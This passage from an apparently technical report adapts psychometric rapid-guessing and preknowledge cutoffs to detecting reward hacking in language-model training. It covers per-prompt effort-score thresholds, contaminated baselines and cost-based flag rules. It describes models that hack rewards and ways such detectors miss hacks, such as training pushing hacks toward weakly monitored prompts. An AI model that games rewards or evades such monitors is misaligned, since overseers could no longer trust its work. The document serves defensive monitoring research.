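The cutoff that would have produced the fewest errors in each simulated sample averaged about 0.44 seconds. The study compared these cutoffs with those from five methods. Two were the cumulative-proportion and lognormal-mixture methods. A third also looked for the dip in the fitted mixture, but on the log scale. The fourth, the mixture quantile, set the cutoff so that the share of flagged responses matched the estimated share of guesses. The fifth automated the inspection of the histogram.

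In the table, a cutoff counts as found only if it is shorter than the typical engaged response. A negative bias means the cutoffs were too short on average.

| Method | Cutoff found | Bias (milliseconds) | Standard deviation of cutoffs (milliseconds) | Cutoff set when nobody guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative proportion | 75.0% | +39 | 279 | 13.6% |
| Automated histogram inspection | 35.8% | −44 | 98 | 0% |
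| Mixture quantile | 99.7% | +189 | 135 | under 0.1% |
| Lognormal mixture | 98.2% | −91 | 37 | under 0.1% |
| Lognormal mixture, log scale | 52.2% | −113 | 27 | under 0.1% |

The cumulative-proportion method had the smallest bias, but only because cutoffs that were much too short offset cutoffs that were much too long. Its cutoffs varied over seven times as much as those from the lognormal mixture. It was also sensitive to how often guessers chose the correct option. Half of its failures to find a cutoff came from the one-third of conditions in which guessers did 5 points better than chance.

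Histogram inspection found no cutoff in 99.7% of cases with heavy overlap. With little overlap, nearly all of its failures were in the samples of 500 people.

The lognormal mixture was the most dependable method in Holopainen and colleagues' simulation, but it had an advantage because they drew the response times from two lognormal distributions, as the method assumes.

### Why the best cutoff misses most guesses

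The next table gives the error rates when 10% of responses were guesses. Each total is followed by false flags and then missed guesses, as percentages of all responses. Some totals don't add up exactly because of rounding. Flagging nothing would give an error rate of 10%.

| Cutoff | Little overlap | Heavy overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.5% (0.2 + 1.3) | 6.0% (0.4 + 5.6) |
| Lognormal mixture | 1.8% (0.1 + 1.7) | 6.7% (0.1 + 6.7) |
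| Mixture quantile | 2.2% (1.1 + 1.1) | 9.1% (4.5 + 4.6) |
| Cumulative proportion | 4.7% (2.1 + 2.6) | 7.8% (1.9 + 5.9) |

All of these methods are much better than flagging nothing when there is little overlap, but when overlap is heavy, even the best possible cutoff misses 56% of guesses. The 6.0% error rate looks low only because guesses are rare.

This happens because the cutoff with the fewest errors lies where a response is equally likely to be a guess or a real attempt. With 10% guesses, that is the time t at which

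0.1 × f_guess(t) = 0.9 × f_engaged(t),

where the two f's are the densities of response times for guesses and engaged responses. Engaged responses are nine times as common, so the guess density has to be nine times as high before flagging a response is more likely to be right than wrong.

With the heavy-overlap distributions, the two sides are equal at about 0.5 seconds. A cutoff there misses 58% of guesses and wrongly flags 0.5% of engaged responses, so the error rate is 0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.005, or about 6.2%. The simulated figure is slightly lower because Holopainen and colleagues picked the best cutoff for each sample after seeing which responses were guesses.

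Raising the cutoff to 1 second would catch 61% of the guesses, but it would also flag 12% of the engaged responses. The total error rate would be about 15%, which is worse than flagging nothing. A designer might still want the longer cutoff if a missed guess does much more harm than a false flag.

When guesses were only 5% of responses, heavy overlap made two of the methods nearly useless. The mixture quantile had an error rate of 5.1% and the cumulative-proportion method 4.8%, compared with 5.0% for flagging nothing. The error rate was 3.5% for the lognormal mixture and 3.1% for the best possible cutoff.

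The heavy-overlap conditions are somewhat extreme, because about a quarter of their "rapid" guesses took longer than a typical engaged response. Holopainen and colleagues accept that such slow responses might be better described as partial engagement. Even with these excluded, the best possible cutoff misses about two-fifths of the remaining guesses.

### Cutoffs where nobody guessed

In the conditions without guessing, the correct result was no cutoff, but the cumulative-proportion method set a plausible-looking one in 13.6% of cases and one that was too long to use in another 3.3%.

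Nearly all of these cutoffs were for questions of medium or high difficulty. In every condition, stronger students tended to answer faster, so the fastest responses to a hard question came mostly from strong students, whose accuracy was above chance. As the running total came to include slower and weaker students, its accuracy fell below chance. The method treated that crossing point as the end of guessing.

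These false cutoffs averaged 0.79 seconds, which would flag about 5% of engaged responses. Because stronger students tended to answer faster, they would receive most of the flags. A designer can catch the mistake by checking the accuracy of the fastest answers. If that accuracy is well above chance, those students were probably not guessing.

### Questions without a cutoff

The lognormal mixture's 98.2% success rate doesn't hold for longer questions. In their mutual-information paper, Holopainen and colleagues applied the two leading methods to the 98 PISA 2022 mathematics questions, each answered by between 856 and 1,584 Finnish students. The cumulative-proportion method found cutoffs for 64 of the questions and the lognormal mixture for 68. Repeating the analysis could change the second number slightly, because the fitting procedure starts from random values.

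Even these counts are generous, since they include cutoffs that nobody should use, such as the cumulative-proportion cutoff of 159 seconds for question C.

The mixture method failed on 30 questions and the cumulative-proportion method on 34. Using one as a backup for the other would have left between 0 and 30 questions without a cutoff, depending on how many questions both methods failed on, which is unknown.

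A second simulation in the same paper used more realistic response times, with engaged responses peaking at 22 or 60 seconds. The cumulative-proportion method found a cutoff in 72.9% of cases, and the lognormal mixture method found one in 77.7%. The mixture method failed mainly because one peak hid the other. When it found a cutoff, its error rate was close to the lowest possible.

The mutual-information method found a cutoff every time. Its errors were close to the minimum when engaged students did much better than chance, but they could be far higher when those students' accuracy was close to chance.

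### When fitting is worth the cost

Fitting a cutoff to each question is worthwhile when someone will act on single responses or individual scores and the questions need very different amounts of time. It also requires hundreds of responses per question, and most guesses must be much faster than real attempts. If the response times of guesses and real attempts overlap heavily, a fitted cutoff can avoid false flags, but it will miss more than half of the guesses.

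Someone also has to check the results. Holopainen and colleagues recommend trying a mixture method first and rejecting it if the fast group makes up more than about 20% of responses, since rapid guesses average about 10% on low-stakes tests. They would also discard any cutoff longer than the question's median response time. If the mixture method doesn't give a usable cutoff, they would use the cumulative-proportion method instead.

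A constant cutoff works about as well as item-specific ones when only group averages matter, or when the questions take similar amounts of time. It still has to suit the test. In the vocabulary simulation, a three-second cutoff would flag about 84% of engaged responses, because most people who tried answered within that time.

Small samples also favor a simple rule. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (Meyer, Griston and colleagues, 2026) had 777 usable responses to a 20-question survey, collected from 55 courses. If 5% of the answers to a question were guesses, only about 39 guesses would be available to fit its cutoff. The hardest condition in the simulation, with 500 people and 5% guessing, had 25 guesses.

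For adaptive tests with thousands of questions, Holopainen and colleagues suggest using either a constant cutoff or a percentage of each question's mean response time. The percentage is often the better choice because it adjusts to the question. On Soland and colleagues' reading test, answers flagged by a 10% cutoff were correct about as often as random guesses would be.

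## Fitting cutoffs to individual prompts

Collecting enough responses to set a separate cutoff is much easier for a prompt than for a test question, because someone monitoring a model can send it the same prompt as often as the budget allows, while a test designer has to wait for hundreds of people to answer. Choosing a method is harder, because one of the main signs of a rapid guess is that the answer is usually wrong, and hacked responses lack this sign.

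### Which testing methods carry over

The cumulative-proportion method, which sets the cutoff where accuracy leaves chance level, doesn't work on hacks. Suppose a model gives 200 responses to a question with four options. Forty are hacks, and all of them earn the reward. The other 160 are honest, take more effort and earn the reward half the time. If the responses are ordered from least to most effort, the running share that earn the reward starts at 100% and ends at 60%. It never falls to the chance level of 25%, so the method gives no cutoff.

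The mutual-information method measures any link between speed and correctness, so it could detect an unusually high success rate among low-effort responses. But a detector for reward hacking should be applied only to responses that earned the reward. Those all count as correct, so the mutual information is zero at every trial cutoff.

Methods that use only response times can work with effort scores instead. But the histogram and mixture methods depend on there being two groups of responses to the same question, and a model in training may not produce both at once. Nearly all its responses to a prompt are honest before it learns the hack, and nearly all are hacks once it has learned the hack thoroughly, so at either stage the distribution of scores has only one peak.

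### Test takers who have seen the question

Preknowledge, where a test taker has seen a question before the test, is a closer parallel to reward hacking. *Testing for aberrant behavior in response time modeling* (2014) describes the typical sign as a quick, correct answer to a difficult question. The test taker gets full credit without doing the work, much like a model that copies a leaked answer.

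To recognize an answer as too quick, a researcher needs to know how long this person would normally take on this question. Twenty seconds may be normal for a fast person on a short question but suspicious for a slow person on a long one. Van der Linden and Guo (2008), in *Bayesian Procedures for Identifying Aberrant Response-Time Patterns in Adaptive Testing*, used a lognormal model that separates the person's speed from the time the question requires. In a simple version, as in the latent-class model of engagement, a person's log time is normally distributed with variance κ, and its mean is the time the question requires minus the person's speed.

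*Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data* (Chen, Lu and Moustaki, 2019) adds preknowledge to this model. When a person with preknowledge answers a leaked question, the average log time falls by γ and the log odds of a correct answer rise by δ. The model estimates which people had preknowledge and which questions had leaked, without labels for either.

Chen and colleagues applied the model to a professional licensing exam with 170 questions and 1,624 test takers. The testing program had already flagged 41 test takers as likely cheaters and 64 questions as leaked, partly based on outside information. The researchers kept these labels out of the model and used them only to check its results.

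With γ estimated at 0.62 and δ at 0.81, preknowledge cut the time spent on a leaked question to about 54% of normal (exp(−0.62) = 0.54) and raised a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 69%.

This effect is large on average but hard to detect in a single response. The estimate of κ was 0.80, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.90 on the log scale, so preknowledge lowered the log time by only 0.7 standard deviations. A cutoff that flags the fastest 5% of ordinary answers would catch about 17% of answers that came from preknowledge.

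The method did much better on people and questions than on single responses, because it could combine many responses for each person or question. The table gives the AUC for ranking labeled cheaters above unlabeled people, and labeled leaked questions above unlabeled questions.

| Evidence | People | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average log time, without the model | 0.717 | 0.606 |
| Model, using answers only | 0.868 | 0.836 |
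| Model, using answers and times | 0.892 | 0.867 |

Some of the labels may be wrong, so these figures are approximate. Chen and colleagues recommend treating a flag as a reason to investigate further.

Effort scores can separate hacked from honest responses far better than times separated these test takers. For example, in the self-commitment study by Shen, Wang and colleagues, a model that could see the answer typically needed almost none of its reasoning. A cutoff on single responses can work when the difference is that large.

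The model also needs a baseline for normal behavior. Chen and colleagues assume that any departure from the baseline comes from preknowledge, and suggest checking this assumption on past tests with no leaked questions. In *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations*, Qian, Staniewska and colleagues (2016) estimated the parameters from one sample and applied them to people who took the exam late in its use, when questions might have leaked. On one exam, 2 of 111 questions and 2 of 1,172 candidates looked suspicious. They found no sign of preknowledge on a second, adaptive exam. Comparing a trained model with its initial policy works the same way.

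### Latency-Response Theory

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, adapted this kind of test model to language models. They replaced response time with the number of tokens in the chain of thought. For model i and question j, their equations are

P(Rᵢⱼ = 1) = Φ(aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ)

log Tᵢⱼ ~ N(ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ, λⱼ)

(θᵢ, τᵢ) ~ N(0, Σ), where both variances are 1 and the correlation is ρ.

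The first equation is about correctness. Rᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer is right, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θᵢ is the model's ability, aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and bⱼ is lower for harder questions.

The second equation describes length, where Tᵢⱼ is the number of reasoning tokens and τᵢ is the model's speed. A faster model writes less. φⱼ is how strongly speed affects length on question j, and λⱼ is the variance that speed does not explain. The most useful parameter for setting cutoffs is ωⱼ, each question's average log length for a model of average speed.

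To turn this into a detector, subtract the expected log length from the actual one and divide by the standard deviation:

zᵢⱼ = (log Tᵢⱼ − ωⱼ + φⱼτᵢ) / √λⱼ.

This standardized residual has a standard normal distribution if the model is correct. A lower value means a shorter response than expected, and only 5% of ordinary responses fall below −1.645. The 5% cutoff in tokens is therefore

exp(ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ − 1.645√λⱼ).

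In an invented example, two questions have ω = 8 and ω = 6, the model has average speed (τ = 0), and the standard deviation is 0.5, which makes λ = 0.25.

| | Long question | Short question |
|---|---|---|
| Median length, exp(ω) | 2,981 tokens | 403 tokens |
| 5% cutoff | 1,310 tokens | 177 tokens |

A single cutoff of 1,310 tokens for both questions would flag about 99% of ordinary responses to the short one. A single cutoff of 177 tokens would flag almost no responses to the long one and would miss a hacked response of 600 tokens.

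The speed term moves both cutoffs together. If φ is 0.4 on both questions and the model is one standard deviation slower than average, the cutoffs rise to about 1,954 and 264 tokens. This adjustment can also hide hacking. If a model hacks every prompt and writes half as much as before, it will look fast, and its cutoffs will fall to match. Its speed should therefore be estimated only from clean prompts.

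Xu and colleagues built their model to rank language models, not to detect hacking. They tested more than 80 open models on four sets of competition mathematics questions. Including length improved their model. In one test, the version with length had an average error of 0.183 in predicting success on unseen questions, compared with 0.269 for a model that used only correctness.

Padding already makes length a poor measure for detecting hacks, and the results show two more problems with it. Stronger models tended to write longer reasoning on all four sets, so a model's reasoning may get longer relative to the cutoff as it improves in training, whether or not it hacks. On AIME25, the hardest set, some models wrote short reasoning and got the answer wrong, and a length cutoff would flag those failures as low effort.

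The same formula could use the TRACE score or the share of reasoning the model needed, with a separate average and standard deviation for each prompt. Someone monitoring one model doesn't need to estimate ω, φ and τ separately, because together they amount to the model's own average on that prompt. *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* similarly avoids fitting a larger model for people by subtracting the question's average log time and then the person's, and dividing by the standard deviation.

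The normal distribution may not suit a new score, however. Even for response times, *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times* found that the lognormal assumption failed for 62 of 170 questions on one test. TRACE scores are likely to fit worse, because they have a maximum and many responses reach it. Setting the cutoff at a quantile of the observed scores avoids assuming any distribution.

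### Taking a quantile for each prompt

Wang and colleagues suggest two ways to improve their single cutoff but leave both for future work. One is to set it using a small collection of prompts believed to have no loopholes, and the other is to use a percentile of the scores instead of the average. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of per-prompt cutoffs on the TRACE score, so the case for them rests on statistical reasoning and the experience of test designers.

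A per-prompt version could work as follows.

1. Make a clean copy of the prompt, without leaked answers, problem numbers or anything else the task doesn't need.
2. Have the initial policy answer the clean copy many times.
3. Keep the responses that earn the reward, and calculate their TRACE scores.
4. Set the cutoff at a high quantile, such as the score that only 5% of these responses exceed.
5. During training, flag any rewarded response to the original prompt that scores above the cutoff.

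For a score on which lower means less effort, the cutoff would be a low quantile instead.

The number of clean samples limits how low a false-flag rate the operator can guarantee. Suppose a prompt has n clean scores, and the score of a new honest response comes from the same distribution. Whatever that distribution is, each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one exceeds all the others with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). If the detector flags only responses that score above every clean sample, guaranteeing a false-flag rate of at most 5% requires 19 clean samples, and 1% requires 99.

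More generally, a cutoff at the kth highest of n clean scores has a false-flag rate of at most k/(n + 1).

| Clean, rewarded samples | Cutoff | Highest possible false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Highest score | 20% |
| 9 | Highest score | 10% |
| 19 | Highest score | 5% |
| 99 | Fifth-highest score | 5% |
| 99 | Highest score | 1% |

These rates are averages over all the samples the operator might have drawn. With 19 samples, an unlucky draw can put the cutoff too low, and about 14% of prompts will have an actual false-flag rate above 10%. With 99 samples and a cutoff at the fifth-highest score, only about 2.5% of prompts will exceed that rate.

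Only rewarded responses count toward these totals, so harder prompts require more sampling. If the initial policy solves a prompt 30% of the time, the operator needs about 63 responses to get 19 successes. At a 5% success rate, the operator needs about 380 responses, or about 1,980 to get the 99 successes required for a 1% guarantee. Collecting 63 responses to every problem in Wang and colleagues' mathematics training set would take about 1.5 million responses. Each success also needs its own set of forced answers to compute its TRACE score.

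On very easy prompts, some clean responses may have the maximum TRACE score. The cutoff is then also the maximum, so no response can exceed it. The guarantee still holds, but only because the detector never flags anything.

### Equal false-flag rates are not always best

Fitting a 5% quantile to every prompt spreads the false flags evenly, but it doesn't necessarily catch more hacks. The next table compares the single cutoff of 0.724 with two kinds of per-prompt cutoff, using the invented easy and hard prompts from earlier. Honest responses averaged 0.60 on easy prompts and 0.25 on hard ones, and hacked responses averaged 0.85.

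| | Single cutoff | 5% quantile for each prompt | Midpoint for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs (easy, hard) | 0.724, 0.724 | 0.764, 0.414 | 0.725, 0.550 |
| False flags, easy prompt | 10.7% | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| False flags, hard prompt | almost none | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| Hacks missed, easy prompt | 10.4% | 19.6% | 10.6% |
| Hacks missed, hard prompt | 10.4% | almost none | 0.1% |

On average, the 5% quantiles miss 9.8% of hacks, only slightly fewer than the single cutoff's 10.4%, with almost the same number of false flags. They catch more hacks on the hard prompt but miss more on the easy one. The quantile for the hard prompt is also needlessly low. Raising it from 0.414 to 0.550 would remove nearly all the false flags and still catch nearly all the hacks.

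Cutoffs set midway between the average honest and hacked scores cut the missed hacks by half without adding false flags. But setting them requires knowing how hacked responses score, which an operator can't learn from clean samples. An operator with only clean samples could still use a 1% false-flag rate on prompts where honest scores are far from the maximum, and accept more false flags on easy prompts if missed hacks would cause serious problems.

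### Borrowing from similar prompts

When a prompt has too few rewarded responses to estimate its own quantile, the operator can pool its scores with those from prompts of similar difficulty. Ten prompts with four rewarded responses each give 40 scores, enough for a 5% cutoff. The false-flag rate then applies to the group, and individual prompts can have much higher or lower rates.

Researchers who study tutoring software face a similar problem. In *Understanding Student Effort Using Response-Time Propensities During Problem Solving*, Borchers, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that time on a task can't show whether a student is working carefully or has met a harder problem. They used records from 794 students in six American schools to estimate each student's usual pace and the usual time for each skill. Pooling prompts by skill as well as difficulty would apply the same idea and keep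 recall questions apart from long calculations.

Between using only a prompt's own scores and using only the group's, there is a compromise called shrinkage. It estimates the prompt's average honest score as

w × (prompt's own mean) + (1 − w) × (group mean), with w = n / (n + W/B).

Here n is the number of clean samples for the prompt, W is the variance of scores within a prompt, and B is the variance of the true averages between prompts in the group. The prompt's own mean gets more weight when the prompt has more clean samples or when the true averages in the group differ more.

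The formula also shows when a separate mean becomes worthwhile. The expected squared error of the prompt's own mean is W/n. If the operator uses the group mean instead, it is B. The two are equal when

n = W/B,

that is, when the number of samples equals the within-prompt variance divided by the between-prompt variance. With fewer samples, the single group mean is more accurate. With more, the prompt's own mean is.

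In an invented group of similar prompts, the standard deviation is 0.10 for scores within a prompt and 0.05 for the prompts' true averages. So W is 0.01, B is 0.0025, and the break-even point is four samples. The group mean is 0.40, and one prompt's samples average 0.50.

| Samples | Weight on own mean | Estimate | Typical error, own mean | Typical error, group mean | Typical error, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
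| 1 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.022 |

Shrinkage has the smallest error in every row. The difference is greatest at the break-even point, where the other two are equally good.

The break-even point can be much lower when the group mixes easy and hard prompts. For the earlier pair with averages of 0.60 and 0.25, B is about 0.031 and W is 0.01, so W/B is about 0.3, and even one clean sample predicts a prompt's average better than the overall mean does. Sorting prompts into groups by difficulty removes most of the variation between prompts, so separate cutoffs help less.

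An average is not yet a cutoff. If scores are roughly normal, the 5% cutoff is

estimate + 1.645 × √(W + V),

where V is the squared typical error of the estimate. This gives 0.62 for the prompt with four samples and 0.65 with sixteen. The calculation needs fewer samples than a quantile does, but it gives up the guarantee. It also assumes that every prompt in the group has the same spread, which is doubtful for prompts near the maximum score.

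### When the initial policy already hacks

The main danger of a per-prompt cutoff is that the initial policy may already be hacking that prompt. The operator would then treat the scores of hacked responses as normal.

Suppose the operator collects 19 baseline responses to the original prompt, which contains a loophole, and sets the cutoff at their highest score. Hacks score well above honest responses on this prompt, and later hacks score about the same as early ones. If k of the baseline responses are hacks, a later hack exceeds the cutoff with probability 1/(k + 1).

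| Hacks among the 19 baseline responses | Later hacks flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | nearly all |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 19 | 5% |

In the last row, the detector flags hacks at the rate it was supposed to flag honest responses. A single cutoff of 0.724 would still catch about 90% of the hacks in the earlier example. This cutoff is based on many prompts, so a few bad ones barely affect it. If the initial policy always hacks one prompt in a hundred, the policy's average score rises only from 0.425 to about 0.429.

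Even a low rate of hacking can spoil a per-prompt baseline. If the initial policy hacks a prompt 5% of the time, 62% of baselines with 19 responses will contain at least one hack. Collecting more responses doesn't solve this. With 99 responses and a cutoff at the fifth-highest score, there is still a 56% chance of at least five hacks, which is enough to put the cutoff among the hacked scores.

This is most likely with loopholes that a model can recognize without training, such as a note containing the correct answer. Wang and colleagues did not study such cases in depth, but they suggest percentile cutoffs as one remedy. A high percentile of a prompt's own scores protects against only a small share of hacks, so a percentile taken over clean prompts is safer.

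The simplest remedy is to collect the baseline from a clean copy of the prompt, as in the procedure above. This works when the problem number leaks the answer, but not when the checker is faulty. If the checker accepts any negative number, for example, the operator would need a second checker or a person to confirm the rewarded answers. The operator also can't be sure of having removed a loophole they don't know about.

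Another remedy is to use the cutoff from clean prompts of similar difficulty. The measure of difficulty also has to be unaffected by hacking. A prompt that the initial policy hacks will have a low failure rate, so sorting by failure rate would put a hacked olympiad problem among the easy prompts, where the cutoff is high and the hack would pass. Better measures are the failure rate on the clean copy of the prompt and a label from the problem's source, such as "olympiad".

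The operator can also limit how far a prompt's cutoff may rise above its group's. Shrinkage limits the rise only weakly, and its effect fades as the operator collects more contaminated data. If all the baseline responses to a prompt are hacks that average 0.85, and the group mean is 0.40, the estimate in the earlier example is 0.625 with four samples but 0.76 with sixteen. A fixed limit avoids this, but it causes more false flags on prompts that really are easier than the rest of their group.

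When hacks make up less than half of the baseline, the median is a more robust starting point for the cutoff than a high quantile. If 10 of 99 responses to the hard prompt are hacks, the median moves only from 0.25 to about 0.265. The operator can then add a margin to the median based on how much honest scores vary on clean prompts. This method fails once most of the responses are hacks.

Finally, the operator can look for suspicious prompts before training starts. A hard prompt is worth inspecting if the initial policy shows much less effort on it than on similar ones. Chen, Lu and Moustaki's model is similarly designed to detect leaked questions as well as people who cheat. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on data in which only some problems had a loophole, then sorted its responses into two clusters by TRACE score. A language model asked to compare the clusters correctly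 identified that the problem numbers leaked the answers. When they instead formed the clusters from the labels of a monitor that read the reasoning, the comparison did not reveal the loophole.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Some training methods already produce several responses to each prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, compares the rewards of the responses in each group. A detector could also compare their effort scores and flag any rewarded response that took far less effort than the others. The responses come from the current model and the same prompt, so the detector doesn't require a stored baseline.

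The closest published evidence comes from the Patronus benchmark, in which detectors read transcripts instead of measuring effort. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested language models on 517 synthetic coding transcripts, 249 of them benign, shown one at a time or in clusters of five or ten. GPT-5.2, the best detector, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% in clusters. Each score is the average of the F1 for hacked transcripts and the F1 for benign ones, not the percentage of hacks caught.

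Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most, by 34 percentage points. When it was given transcripts one at a time, everything it flagged was a real hack, but it missed most hacks. Being given other transcripts for comparison apparently made it flag more readily.

This is only indirect support for comparing responses to the same prompt. The clusters are similar in size to GRPO groups, but each transcript was written for its own scenario, so the detectors were comparing different tasks. The instructions may also explain part of the improvement. The detector's published instructions are to compare several transcripts and find the outliers, which makes little sense when there is only one.

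Deshpande and colleagues varied the share of benign transcripts in a cluster from 25% to 90%, and all the detectors got better at identifying the type of hack as that share rose. Detectors seem to need enough honest work to compare with the hacks.

An effort-based comparison would have the same weakness. Suppose the detector compares each response with the median of its group of eight. If the model hacks the prompt 30% of the time, about 19% of groups will contain at least four hacks, and their median will no longer represent honest work. At a hack rate of 90%, all eight responses will be hacks in 43% of groups. The comparison is therefore most useful early in training, while hacks are rare. Later, the operator needs scores from before the model learned the hack.

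## Choosing the balance between false flags and missed cases

The cutoffs so far have come from conventions, such as flagging 5% of honest responses or taking the midpoint between two averages. These conventions don't account for whether catching one more hack is worth ten more false flags, which depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common hacks are. Once an operator puts numbers on both, they can calculate the cutoff for each prompt that minimizes the expected harm.

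### The cost rule

Consider the responses to one prompt that get effort score s. Let b be the fraction of all responses to that prompt that are hacked, F the harm from a false flag, and M the harm from a missed case. Let h(s) be the density of that score among hacked responses, and n(s) its density among honest ones.

Flagging these responses is a mistake for the honest ones, and the cost is proportional to (1 − b) × n(s) × F. Letting them pass is a mistake for the hacked ones, and the cost is proportional to b × h(s) × M. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

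h(s) / n(s) > ((1 − b) / b) × (F / M).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among hacked responses than among honest ones. The right side doesn't depend on the response.

If 10% of responses are hacks and both errors are equally bad, a score is worth flagging only when it is at least nine times as common among hacks as among other responses. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false flag, the operator should flag any score that is more common among hacks than among other responses. When only 1% of responses are hacks, the required ratio is 99 if the errors are equally bad and 11 if a missed case is nine times as bad. The best cutoffs in the rapid-guessing simulations followed the same rule, with both errors weighted equally.

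### One cutoff on the probability, several on the score

The rule has a second form. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a response with score s is a hack is

p = b × h(s) / [b × h(s) + (1 − b) × n(s)],

and the likelihood ratio passes the cost rule exactly when

p > F / (F + M).

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false flag, an operator should flag every response that has more than a 10% chance of being a hack. The same 10% cutoff applies to every prompt with that ratio, because the probability already accounts for the prompt's difficulty and base rate.

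In the earlier example, a score of 0.60 is average for honest responses to the easy prompt but far above normal on the hard one. With a 10% base rate of hacks on both prompts, a response scoring 0.60 has a 0.5% chance of being a hack on the easy prompt and a 69% chance on the hard one. A single probability cutoff of 10% therefore flags the response only on the hard prompt, which means the raw-score cutoff differs between the two prompts.

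So it can be right to use one cutoff for probabilities but many for scores. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied courts deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. They proved that if every detention costs the same and every violent crime does the same harm, the best rule is to detain anyone whose probability of committing a violent crime exceeds a single threshold, whatever group they belong to.

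This works only if the probability is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the responses given a 30% probability are hacks. It also has to be calibrated for each kind of prompt. In the example, about 1% of responses scoring 0.60 are hacks when the two prompts are pooled. A model fitted to the pooled data would give both responses a 1% probability, so a cutoff on its output would be equivalent to a single cutoff on the raw score.

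For normally distributed scores with the same spread, the log odds of a hack are

ln(b / (1 − b)) + (gap / variance) × (s − midpoint),

where the gap is the distance between the average hacked and honest scores. The slope is 25 on the easy prompt and 60 on the hard one. An operator who fits a logistic regression to labeled responses therefore needs to let the effect of the score vary with difficulty, and adding difficulty as a separate term is not enough.

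Probabilities that a language model gives when asked still need to be calibrated, as Quan and colleagues showed in tests where GPT-5 Nano raised many false flags.

### The cheapest cutoffs for the two prompts

Rearranging the log odds gives the cheapest cutoff on the raw score:

cutoff = midpoint + (variance / gap) × ln K,

where K is the right side of the cost rule. With a 10% base rate on both prompts and missed cases nine times as costly, K is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The cutoffs are then the midpoints, 0.725 for the easy prompt and 0.55 for the hard one.

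The table compares per-prompt cutoffs with other rules on 1,000 responses, half to each of two prompts. Each false flag adds 1 to a rule's penalty, and each missed hack adds 9.

| Rule | False flags, of 900 honest | Hacks missed, of 100 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff of 0.724 | 48 | 10.4 | 142 |
| Cheapest single cutoff, 0.697 | 74 | 6.3 | 131 |
| 5% false flags on each prompt | 45 | 9.8 | 133 |
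| Cheapest equal rate, 6.3% on each prompt | 57 | 8.3 | 131 |
| Cost rule on each prompt | 48 | 5.3 | 96 |

As before, the midpoints miss about half as many hacks as the single cutoff of 0.724, with the same number of false flags.

Per-prompt cutoffs that hold the false-flag rate at 5% on every prompt do slightly worse than the best single cutoff. In this example, per-prompt cutoffs save money only if the operator lets the false-flag rates differ, with 10.6% on the easy prompt and 0.1% on the hard one.

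Equal rates waste so much because the 5% cutoff passes responses with up to a 23% chance of being hacks on the easy prompt, while flagging some with about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being hacks on the hard prompt.

### When equal false-flag rates are still worth having

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have argued over the same choice for groups of people instead of prompts. In data from Broward County, Florida, black defendants who did not reoffend were more than twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled risky. One proposed remedy is equalized odds, which *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) defines as equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates across groups. It is meant to keep any group from bearing more of an algorithm's mistakes than another.

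Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed that if the only fairness condition is equal false positive rates, the best rule generally needs a different probability threshold for each group, such as 20% for black defendants and 10% for white ones. Such a rule releases some people who are riskier than others it detains. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that false positive rates can matter to fairness only indirectly. It accepts different thresholds when the groups' interests differ, for example if detention does more social harm in one group.

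That exception also applies to prompts. If a hack on one prompt would do ten times as much damage as a hack on another, the two prompts have different values of M and should have different probability cutoffs.

The fairness argument mostly doesn't apply to model responses, because falsely flagging one doesn't punish a person. It does apply to tests that people take. A naturally fast reader who repeatedly loses credit for real answers has a legitimate complaint, even if the cutoff reduces the average harm from errors.

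The better reasons for setting the same false-flag rate for every prompt are practical. An operator who has only clean samples can't apply the cost rule but can still guarantee a false-flag rate.

Equal rates also keep the total number of flags steady when the mix of prompts changes. Under the cost rule, 10,000 honest responses split evenly between the two prompts produce about 535 false flags. If 60% are to the easy prompt, the number rises to about 639. Someone watching the total might mistake this increase for a rise in hacking. With a 5% false-flag rate on each prompt, the expected number is 500 for any mix.

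The cost rule has another weakness if a model trains against the detector. It misses 10.6% of hacks on the easy prompt and almost none on the hard one, so training may push hacks toward prompts where they are more likely to be missed. An operator worried about this might accept a higher average cost to reduce the highest miss rate on any single prompt.

### How the base rate changes the value of a flag

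With the cost-rule cutoffs of 0.725 and 0.55, about 66% of flags are correct at a 10% base rate, but only about 15% are correct at a 1% base rate.

| Share of flags that are real hacks | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% base rate | 48% | 99% | 66% |
| 1% base rate | 8% | 88% | 15% |

At the lower base rate, a flag on the hard prompt is still good evidence, but a flag on the easy prompt is nearly worthless. A reviewer who sees only the combined figure might ignore flags on both prompts.

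At the lower base rate, the cost rule raises K to 11 and the cutoffs to 0.82 and 0.59. About 54% of flags are then correct, but the detector misses 39% of hacks on the easy prompt. The easy prompt's cutoff moves more than twice as far as the other because its honest and hacked scores are closer together, which makes the base rate matter more.

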